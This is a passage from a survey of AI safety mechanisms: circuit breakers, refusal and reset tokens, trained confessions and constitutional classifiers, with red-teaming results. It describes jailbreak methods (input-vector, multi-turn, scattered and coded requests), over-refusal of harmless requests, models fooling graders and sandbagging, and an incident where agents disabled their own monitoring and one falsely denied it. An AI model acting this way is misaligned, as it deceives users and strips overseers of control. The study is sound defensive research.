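Schwinn and Geisler contradicted the figures for altered input vectors in 2024, when they strengthened that attack and reported a success rate of 100% against both models. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers and checked samples by hand. The classifier had wrongly counted one of 20 answers as a success, and three of 20 apparent failures were real successes.

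Zou and colleagues kept their original figures of 9.6% and 15.7% in the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, and did not respond to the re-evaluation in the main text. They described this kind of attack there as unrealistically strong for language models. That is a fair defence for a company that keeps its model's parameters private, because its customers can send only text. But Zou and colleagues had used the attack to represent worst-case assumptions about an attacker, and under those assumptions it could still elicit harmful answers.

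A later test suggests that the results also depend on which classifier judges the answers. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the released Llama 3 model through its input vectors with six settings and kept the most harmful result for each of 41 requests. HarmBench's classifier counted 90% of these attacks as successes, but a second classifier, StrongREJECT, counted only 29%. Simko and colleagues think that HarmBench's classifier often relies on the first words of an answer, even if the rest is nonsense. In those cases the circuit breaker may have acted late but still prevented a usable answer. This probably doesn't explain the 100% in the earlier test, given the manual checks.

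Circuit breakers have done better against text-only attacks. In the same study, the strongest text attack succeeded 13.75% of the time when scored with HarmBench and 3.75% when scored with StrongREJECT, compared with 52.5% and 40% for the original model.

Informal testing was less favourable. *Breaking circuit breakers* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that a small change to a standard attack could defeat the method. A commenter objected that the attack had been tuned and tested on the same single request. Another commenter pointed to a report that someone had broken Cygnet, a Llama 3 model combining circuit breakers with other safeguards, in three hours. Cygnet's average in the original tests was 0.8%. The post still described circuit breakers as a major step forward.

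Zou and colleagues claimed protection only for single-turn conversations. An attacker can instead approach a harmful request gradually over several turns. According to *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), models often represent the answers in such conversations as more benign than harmful, increasingly so as the conversation continues. A mechanism that responds to harmful activations would then be less likely to trigger. Circuit breakers are generally ineffective here, according to the study, but the evidence is mixed. In *X-Boundary* (2025), which proposes a competing method, circuit breakers tied with that method for the lowest attack success rate under one multi-turn attack on Llama 3 8B.

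### The cost to harmless requests

A circuit breaker raises a false alarm when it refuses or garbles the answer to a harmless request. Zou and colleagues measured this on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the share of requests that led to a refusal or unusually improbable text from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

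Wrong refusals are much more common on harmless requests that sound harmful. *Breaking circuit breakers* reports a test on a sample from OR-Bench, a benchmark of such requests. Llama 3 refused 4% of them, Claude 3 Opus 9%, and Llama 3 with circuit breakers 38.5%. A single word could be enough to trigger a refusal. The model with circuit breakers refused to help a user with Covid who was struggling to breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". But it also caught harmful requests in French and ones with no suspicious vocabulary, so it was not just matching words.

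A benchmark that developers use in training can fail to show that a model has stopped answering some harmless questions. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, by Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), the released Llama 3 model with circuit breakers answered 85.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, about the same as the original model. But Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the data they used to train the model to keep its original behaviour. On harmless prompts from another dataset, WildJailbreak, it answered 52.4%, while the original answered 92.0%.

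Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own circuit breakers on different data, and the results show a trade-off:

| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Success of attacks on input vectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released by Zou and colleagues | 82.0% | 21.7% |
| Retrained by Yousefpour and colleagues | 97.6% | 55.8% |

The retrained version raises fewer false alarms but also stops fewer attacks, much like a probe with a higher threshold. An engineer can change a probe's threshold in seconds, but a circuit breaker has no threshold, so engineers have to retrain it.

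Counting refusals can also miss the damage. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) propose in *AnchorRep* to measure the benign garble rate, the share of harmless requests that get a garbled answer. When they retrained circuit breakers and tested them on the hardest OR-Bench requests, the rate was 22.1% for Mistral and 77.1% for Llama 3. Yet Llama 3's refusal rate fell by 48.6 percentage points, presumably because nonsense does not count as a refusal, and its MT-Bench score dropped by only 0.18. A developer who looked only at those two measures might have concluded that the model had become more helpful.

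These requests are unusually close to being harmful, so the model should garble far fewer answers in ordinary use. Simko and colleagues found that the released Llama 3 model solved about 75% of school arithmetic problems, as many as the original.

### Successors

Several later methods try to control where harmful activations go. RepBend, by Yousefpour and colleagues, pushes them away from their old positions and trains them to resemble one another, aiming for a consistent refusal instead of random text. But when the researchers forced the model to begin a harmful answer, it still produced random tokens. Eight attacks on Llama 3 had an average success rate of 3.1% against RepBend, compared with 8.0% against the released circuit breakers.

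Simko and colleagues show that the original loss doesn't require harmful activations to differ from harmless ones. They replace it with a triplet loss, which for harmful text is

L = max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

Here d is a distance, h and h′ are the old and new activations, and p is the average of the new harmful activations. The loss is zero once h′ is closer to p than to h by at least the margin m. If h′ is 0.5 from p and 0.6 from h, and m is 0.3, the loss is 0.2. If h′ moves to 0.8 from h while staying 0.5 from p, the loss is 0. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from p. When scored with StrongREJECT, attacks on the input vectors succeeded 12% of the time, and 5% after simulated attacks were added to the training. When scored with HarmBench, they succeeded 66% of the time without the simulated attacks and 76% with them.

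AnchorRep defends against attacks developed on one open model and then transferred to another. It trains a model to organise harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model, while other loss terms protect harmless answers. Wertheizer and colleagues tested it on five models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded, and the models gave no garbled answers on OR-Bench. Attacks on the input vectors still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

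These methods do much worse in rival teams' tests. Simko and colleagues found that RepBend reduced Llama 3's accuracy on school arithmetic from 75% to 49%. When Wertheizer and colleagues retrained Mistral with the triplet method, the model garbled 33.6% of harmless answers and lost 32 points on a test of general knowledge. The gap may be partly because researchers tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Yousefpour and colleagues admit that RepBend can be sensitive to the weights in its loss. The field needs a comparison by researchers without a method of their own, and on larger models, since none of the models in these studies had more than 14 billion parameters.

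### An exception without a signal

A circuit breaker resembles a software exception in that it stops a harmful computation from reaching its normal result. But it doesn't send a signal, record a cause or call a handler. The server keeps generating tokens and returns whatever the model produces. The operator doesn't know how often this happens, and so can't tell an attack on the service from a bug that garbles harmless answers.

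The closest match to garbled text in ordinary computing is NaN, the value that replaces an invalid numerical result. Garbled text is harder to detect because it has no fixed form, while software can test for NaN exactly. If an agent garbles a function call, however, the call might fail to parse, and the surrounding software would then raise an ordinary exception.

AnchorRep can make detection even harder. Models trained with it sometimes answer a harmful request with fluent text that has no usable content, such as a description of an invented device called the "Cerebro-Reader 3000". Wertheizer and colleagues call this hollow compliance. Automatic judges counted some of these answers as harmful, so the researchers had to check by hand the attacks that appeared to succeed. A user who received such an answer to a harmless question might believe it.

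A probe could supply the missing signal. Zou and colleagues observed that rerouting clearly changes the direction of the activations and often sharply increases their length. They suggest that a probe could detect these changes, stop the answer and display a message that the request appears harmful. They did not build one, and they illustrate the changes with only a few prompts. An engineer would probably have to train the probe on the modified model, because rerouting moves harmful activations away from the directions that an older probe reads. The operator could then count the probe's detections and send them to a handler, and separate probes for different kinds of harm could indicate a cause. The probe would miss any attack that does not trigger the rerouting.

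A developer could also leave the model unchanged and use a probe to detect harmful content. Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches. They trained probes on the same data and set the thresholds to give about the same rate of false alarms on WildChat. If any token in an answer scored above the threshold, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. The table gives the average attack success rate over five tests.

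| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Circuit breakers did best, even though the probes had the advantage that none of the attacks targeted them. A company that runs its own model may still prefer a probe, even if a few more attacks succeed, because a probe provides a signal, a score and an adjustable threshold. It can also run alongside circuit breakers. If anyone can download the model, a probe offers less protection because a user can leave it out. Circuit breakers are part of the model's parameters, but further training may remove them. Yousefpour and colleagues found that training on harmful data removed RepBend's protection.

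## Can a model be trained to report its own failures?

A circuit breaker can ruin a harmful answer, but it doesn't signal that it has done so. Developers have also trained models to signal failures themselves, either with a special token before or during an answer or with a written report afterwards. The main argument for this is that a model may have information that no outside observer has, and the main objection is that the component making the report may be the one that has failed.

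### A token for "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a single token meaning "I'm not sure" to the model's vocabulary, so that software could detect it more easily than a sentence with the same meaning.

The training needs no labelled questions. The model continues its ordinary training on general text, predicting each next token, and the text itself supplies the right one. Normally the target is a probability of 100% on the right token. When the model's top choice is wrong, the method moves a share λ of the target to the "I don't know" token:

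λ = Π · (1 − p_right / p_max)

Here p_right is the probability the model gives the right token, p_max is the highest probability it gives any token, and Π is a cap, set at 0.5. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and for the last word the model gives "Germany" 50% and "France" 20%. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target becomes 70% on "France" and 30% on "I don't know". If "France" already has the highest probability, λ is 0, and an extra term in the loss penalises any probability on the new token.

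The new token can become the model's top prediction even though the right token always keeps at least half of the target. This can happen when the model lacks a fact and so can't predict which token is right. If ten similar sentences have ten different right answers and λ is 0.3 each time, each answer gets 7% of the target on average and "I don't know" gets 30%.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens in this way, then had it complete factual statements. Their results on three of the five datasets, converted to shares of all the statements, are below.

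| Dataset | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after | "I don't know" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 28.8% | 65.5% | 8.5% | 26.0% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 64.5% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell by more than half with no net loss of right ones. On PopQA, they fell by about 91%, but the model also lost 42% of its right answers. A simplified form of semantic entropy kept about as many right answers on both datasets but let more wrong ones through.

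The method failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, whose predictions collapsed during training. Even Mistral sometimes abstained in words instead of using the token. The researchers read 200 of its incorrect outputs and found that 16% were abstentions such as "unknown" or "mystery", which a program looking for the token would miss.

### Refusal tokens with a threshold

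*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) puts the signal at the start of the reply. In the training data, a "refuse" token comes before every refusal and a "respond" token before every other answer, so the model learns to predict one of the two first. If the model's probability for "refuse" is above a threshold, the software inserts that token, and the model usually goes on to write a refusal. An engineer can therefore adjust the refusal rate by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

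They also tried five refusal tokens, one each for requests that are unsafe, incomplete, impossible to settle, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to the model as if it were a person. These work like exception types in Python. A handler could ask for the missing detail after the token for incomplete requests and block the user after the token for unsafe ones.

The test used Llama 3 8B, with 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Without any token, the trained model wrongly refused 18.2% of the requests it should have answered. With one refusal token it wrongly refused 13.3%, and with five, 11.6%. The five-token model was weak on two categories, so the researchers lowered the threshold for those two to 0.1. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while false refusals rose only to 11.9%. Lowering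 the single token's threshold to 0.1 raised false refusals to 22.8%. All these false refusals were on borderline requests, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer.

The token and the text don't always match. Of 1,048 replies that began with "refuse", a judging model classified 29 as answers, and of 323 that began with "respond", it classified 46 as refusals. An operator who counted only the tokens would miss about 4% of the refusals.

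A token at the start also can't reflect what the model writes after it. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train a model to produce a "red flag" token whenever harmful content appears or is about to appear. The training is meant to change the rest of the model's output very little, so the software around the model has to handle the flag.

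### Taking back an unsafe start

A reset token both signals a failure and triggers a response to it. When the model produces one, the software discards the model's earlier output and gives the user only what comes after the token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models in two stages to produce reset tokens, using requests paired with both a safe and an unsafe answer.

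A safety classifier first finds an opening of the unsafe answer that is already recognisably unsafe. In the first stage, the model receives the request and this opening and learns to continue with the reset token and the safe answer. The loss excludes the opening, so the model doesn't learn to write it. The second stage uses pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. In some pairs, the preferred output is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the other is the full unsafe answer. In others, the preferred output is a safe answer, and the other is a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

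After the first stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 harmful requests. After the second stage, it reset on 49.9%. Its final answers were then unsafe 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.8% to 6.1%.

Many of those resets were probably unnecessary, since the comparison model wrote an unsafe answer only about one time in twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discard safe text, but don't measure how often. Their preference pairs may be part of the cause, because they penalise a reset that leads from a safe opening to an unsafe answer but not a reset from one safe answer to another.

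The false alarms had little effect here. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the server produced about 12% less useful text per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown and kept a similar level of safety. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

Resets also helped when an attacker wrote the opening of the answer, reducing the attack's success rate on Llama from 85.0% to 2.6%. An adaptive attack designed to suppress the token succeeded 21.0% of the time. AutoDAN, an existing method that produces long jailbreaks in a natural style, succeeded 37.0% of the time.

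Discarding the whole answer is wasteful if one sentence on the fifth page is the problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets a model go back to any point and replace the faulty passage, with a separately adjustable rate for each safety policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses one token to name the kind of violation and a second to specify how far to go back. The signal then has a type and a location, as a software exception does. But deleting text can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. (Undoing an agent's actions comes up under what should happen after an alarm.)

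### Confessions after the answer

A report written after the answer can cover all of it, including any shortcuts the model took. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such reports. After the model answers, the software sends a message asking for a confession. The model then lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

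During training, a separate judge scores the model's confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that honestly admits to cheating gets a high reward for the confession and keeps any reward it got by cheating. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke an instruction.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes sentences of the wrong length and adds "(12)" or "(18)" after each, which can fool a judge that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model then reports that it did not follow the word-count instruction.

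OpenAI reports that on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability of a false negative, in which the model breaks an instruction and doesn't confess, averaged 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in half the tests, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of the violations. If it had broken them in a tenth of the tests, it would have failed to confess to 44%. OpenAI's announcement gives no overall false positive rate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, reports that when the bad behaviour was absent, the model mostly either denied it or didn't mention it.

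The follow-up used a somewhat improved version of the training, which made confessions of actual misbehaviour more explicit on most tests. The exception was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to avoid a score that would have kept it from being deployed. A handler would need that reason to tell sabotage from incompetence.

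### Why reward the report separately?

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a coding model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating pays better. Suppose it cheats successfully and earns 1 point. It can easily support an admission by pointing to the trick, so say the confession judge accepts an admission 90% of the time and a denial 50%. If an accepted report also earns 1 point, the expected totals are:

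| | Admit | Deny |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate rewards | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Admission cancels the task reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

OpenAI tested the idea by using the same weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions in the word-count task. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly 100% of its violations.

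The argument fails if the judge accepts denials more often than admissions, which could happen when the misconduct is hard to demonstrate and a false account is easy to write. It also doesn't help when the model hasn't detected its own mistake. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to such undetected mistakes or to ambiguous instructions.

The separation also applies only to the training reward. A model that has acquired a goal of its own still has a reason to hide it if admitting it would lead the developer to retrain the model. A developer who used confessions to decide which answers to penalise would also bring back the incentive to deny failures.

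Confessions can also omit whatever the request for them doesn't ask about, and a model's written reasoning may reveal more. Barak and colleagues compared the two on tests that included detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. In many cases a monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning, which matters more as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

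### Does the model know more than an outside reader?

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on just 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model answers a school-level question wrongly and admits it when asked. In the other half, it answers correctly and confirms that. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden goal that it was ordered to keep secret. In one, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address.

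The original model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model reliably admitted it, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 0.98 and false positive rates of 0% to 1%. It still pursued the hidden goals as often as before.

This is good evidence that training can make a model more willing to disclose a goal, but not that the model knows more than an outsider. The goal was in its prompt, where anyone with access could read it. The training also reduced how often the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61%. That may explain some of the admissions, because the order to keep the goal secret was also a developer's instruction.

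On questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, training it to admit errors using labels from the answer key mostly removed the benefit, while basing the labels on its own mistaken beliefs restored much of it. An answer key that contradicts the model's beliefs may teach it to report something other than what it believes.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with knowledge that outsiders lacked. Other researchers had trained this version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit invented quirks of a reward system, such as a preference for country populations in parentheses, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it can't change the answers. It is then switched on, and the model writes a review that ends in "pass" or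 "fail".

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| The same, reading the original activations | 78.0% | 8.5% |

The ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer, which may explain part of the gap. But the adapter's reviews often described the invented quirks, which an outsider could hardly have guessed, so the model seems to have used private knowledge.

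That knowledge may come from the model's parameters, as a record of what training taught it to do, rather than from the activations behind a particular answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model benefits from access to those activations. But in Dietz and colleagues' best version, the software processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, producing new activations. A version that read the original activations did worse, and with other training data it reached 96.6% detection only at a false positive rate of 22.0%. The comparison isn't clean, because that version also gave the adapter less to work with.

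The reviewer was poor at catching made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known answer" features can respond to a familiar name when the model lacks the fact. If so, making a model more honest would not help it report these errors.

A reviewer inside the model is also open to the same attacks as the rest of the model. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main model, the reviewer never wrongly passed a harmful answer. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer succeeded after about four attempts. Adding one sentence to the review instructions kept a Qwen model's reviewer safe for 50 attempts, but similar changes didn't help a Gemma model.

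### Agents that could raise a concern

A developer can also give an agent a tool for raising concerns, which it can call in the middle of a task to alert a person. This is close to Python's `raise` statement. The call can describe the problem, and because it has a fixed form, software can recognise it and pause the task until somebody responds. Unlike a confession, the call can come before any damage is done. But the agent has to decide to make it, and training that rewards only finished tasks gives it little reason to, just as it discourages a model from saying "I don't know".

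In two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026, AI agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching a chat history. The other removed a program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

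OpenAI tentatively attributes the behavior to "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to complete its task, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The company is working to make monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether its models tend to evade it.

The false denial shows the weakness of relying on self-reports, because the agent that removed the monitor also assured the user that it was still there. The user would have been equally misled whether the agent was deceptive or had lost track of its own changes. The denial was an ordinary reply to a user, though, so it doesn't measure how well trained confessions work. In this case, ordinary software could have provided a simpler safeguard by checking whether the program still included its monitor and raising an exception before launch if it didn't.

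## How do separate classifiers stop a response in progress?

A company that doesn't want to rely on a model to report its own problems can have a second model read the conversation and stop the response. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers. People outside the company have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them, which makes them the most heavily tested classifiers of this kind.

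Anthropic built these classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern is the universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a domain. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little use.

### The first version

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, written in plain English. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned such rules into training data. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers had the examples translated,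 paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent new attacks. They also added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The team used the data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the server sends it to the user, updating its score at every token. Users would have to wait for the whole answer if the classifier checked only finished answers, although that would be simpler.

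The output classifier has to estimate from the first part of an answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the server stops the answer at one token, a low score at the next can't undo the decision, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects each update. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one measure to the other:

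pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · max σ(zⱼ), with the maximum over all tokens j up to t

Here zₜ is the score at token t, σ is the sigmoid, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the value at the third token is 0.2 when ω is 0, 0.45 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1.

When the classifier's score passes the threshold, the server ends the response. This is termination, as in Python, except that the user keeps the text that has already arrived.

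### Two systems behind one set of results

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten questions about weapons with a single jailbreak. A language model graded the answers against checklists based on answers from a model without safeguards.

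None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. To illustrate the effect on an attacker, the researchers assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a weapons process. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could do better by trying again or filling gaps from a textbook.

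Some of the partial successes were also less useful than they looked. Participants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got answers that matched the checklist only because they were very long.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let the server send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug, because the detector had worked and the failure was in the handler.

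The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with rules for chemical weapons only. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In an automated test, it raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14% to over 95%.

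The study's abstract lists these drawbacks alongside the thousands of hours of attacks, but the human attackers never tested the practical version. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public as a jailbreak challenge. HackerOne, a security company that helped run the challenge, describes it in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four participants got past all eight levels. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* cites as a weakness of the first-generation classifiers.

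### Reading the answer together with the request

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that still worked on the first design. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and had the model put it back together. In the other, the attacker had the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier could not interpret because it did not receive the request.

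These disguises make the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49.0%. The gap between the two suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's capability less.

The new version replaces both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, taking the request into account. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts answering it. Cunningham and colleagues needed no new training because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so using it to read answers increased the safeguards' computation by half.

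They reduced the compute needed with a cascade like the one in the Gemini study. A classifier about a third the size of the main one read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to the main one. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer main classifier and better engineering accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from there.

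### Training a probe to watch a stream

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a linear probe. It reads the guarded model's activations at every layer and computes a score for each token. During training, they average the scores over a window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ (w · aₜ₋ₖ + b), summed over k from 0 to M − 1

Here aₜ is the token's activations from all layers joined into one vector, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. The researchers set M to 16 because much shorter and much longer windows worked worse.

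The averaging prevents one odd token from stopping a harmless answer, as the rolling window does in the Gemini study. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25, which gives a 3.7% probability of harm. The odd token alone would give 99.97%.

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window of the last 16 scores, so the server stores only one number per conversation. The moving-average probe in the Gemini study raised many false alarms on very long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test conversations off at 20,000 tokens when comparing probe designs, so their comparison could not have revealed this problem. In their system, though, a high probe score triggers a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

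The training labels cause another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by its own score:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

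BCE is the same loss as for an ordinary linear probe, y is the label, and τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged scores in a harmful exchange are −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The loss is about 0.06, against 2.7 with equal weights, so the probe is barely penalised for rating the harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all of the penalty on the highest-scoring position, which suits a system where a single alarm ends the answer.

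### What the probe saves

The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each coordinate it reads. Cunningham and colleagues take a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, which gives

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier has to run a whole language model. With 4 billion parameters and two operations per parameter, it needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

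In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If those exchanges are of average length, this example comes to

377,000 + 0.055 × 8 billion ≈ 440 million operations per token.

That is about 18 times less than running the classifier on everything, and the probe accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. Simplifying the probe would save almost nothing, so a developer who wants to save more would do better to send fewer exchanges to the second stage.

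The final system also uses the probe's score in the second stage:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives +1 and the classifier −3, the combined score is −0.8. If they give +3 and −1, it is +1.2. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the same data they used to report the result. This inflates the result, but probably only slightly, because equal weights did almost as well.

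### Comparing four systems

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack each stage of the design, using eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk weaknesses | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Flag rate |
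|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost savings are beyond doubt. By Anthropic's estimate, the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

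The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries. If weaknesses turn up independently, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the red-teaming conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and providing sample questions with their grading checklists.

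Differences between the guarded models also matter. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the robustness of the first two systems depends mainly on the classifier rather than the model it guards. That argument is weaker for the final system because its probe reads the guarded model's own activations, so changing the model would also change the detector.

The times to discovery don't clearly rank the systems either. Four attacks on the first system answered all eight questions at half detail, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no such attack against the cascade, where high-risk weaknesses took an average of 33 hours to find. The only high-risk weakness in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery in any of the other systems.

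According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, far fewer than on the 2025 prototype.

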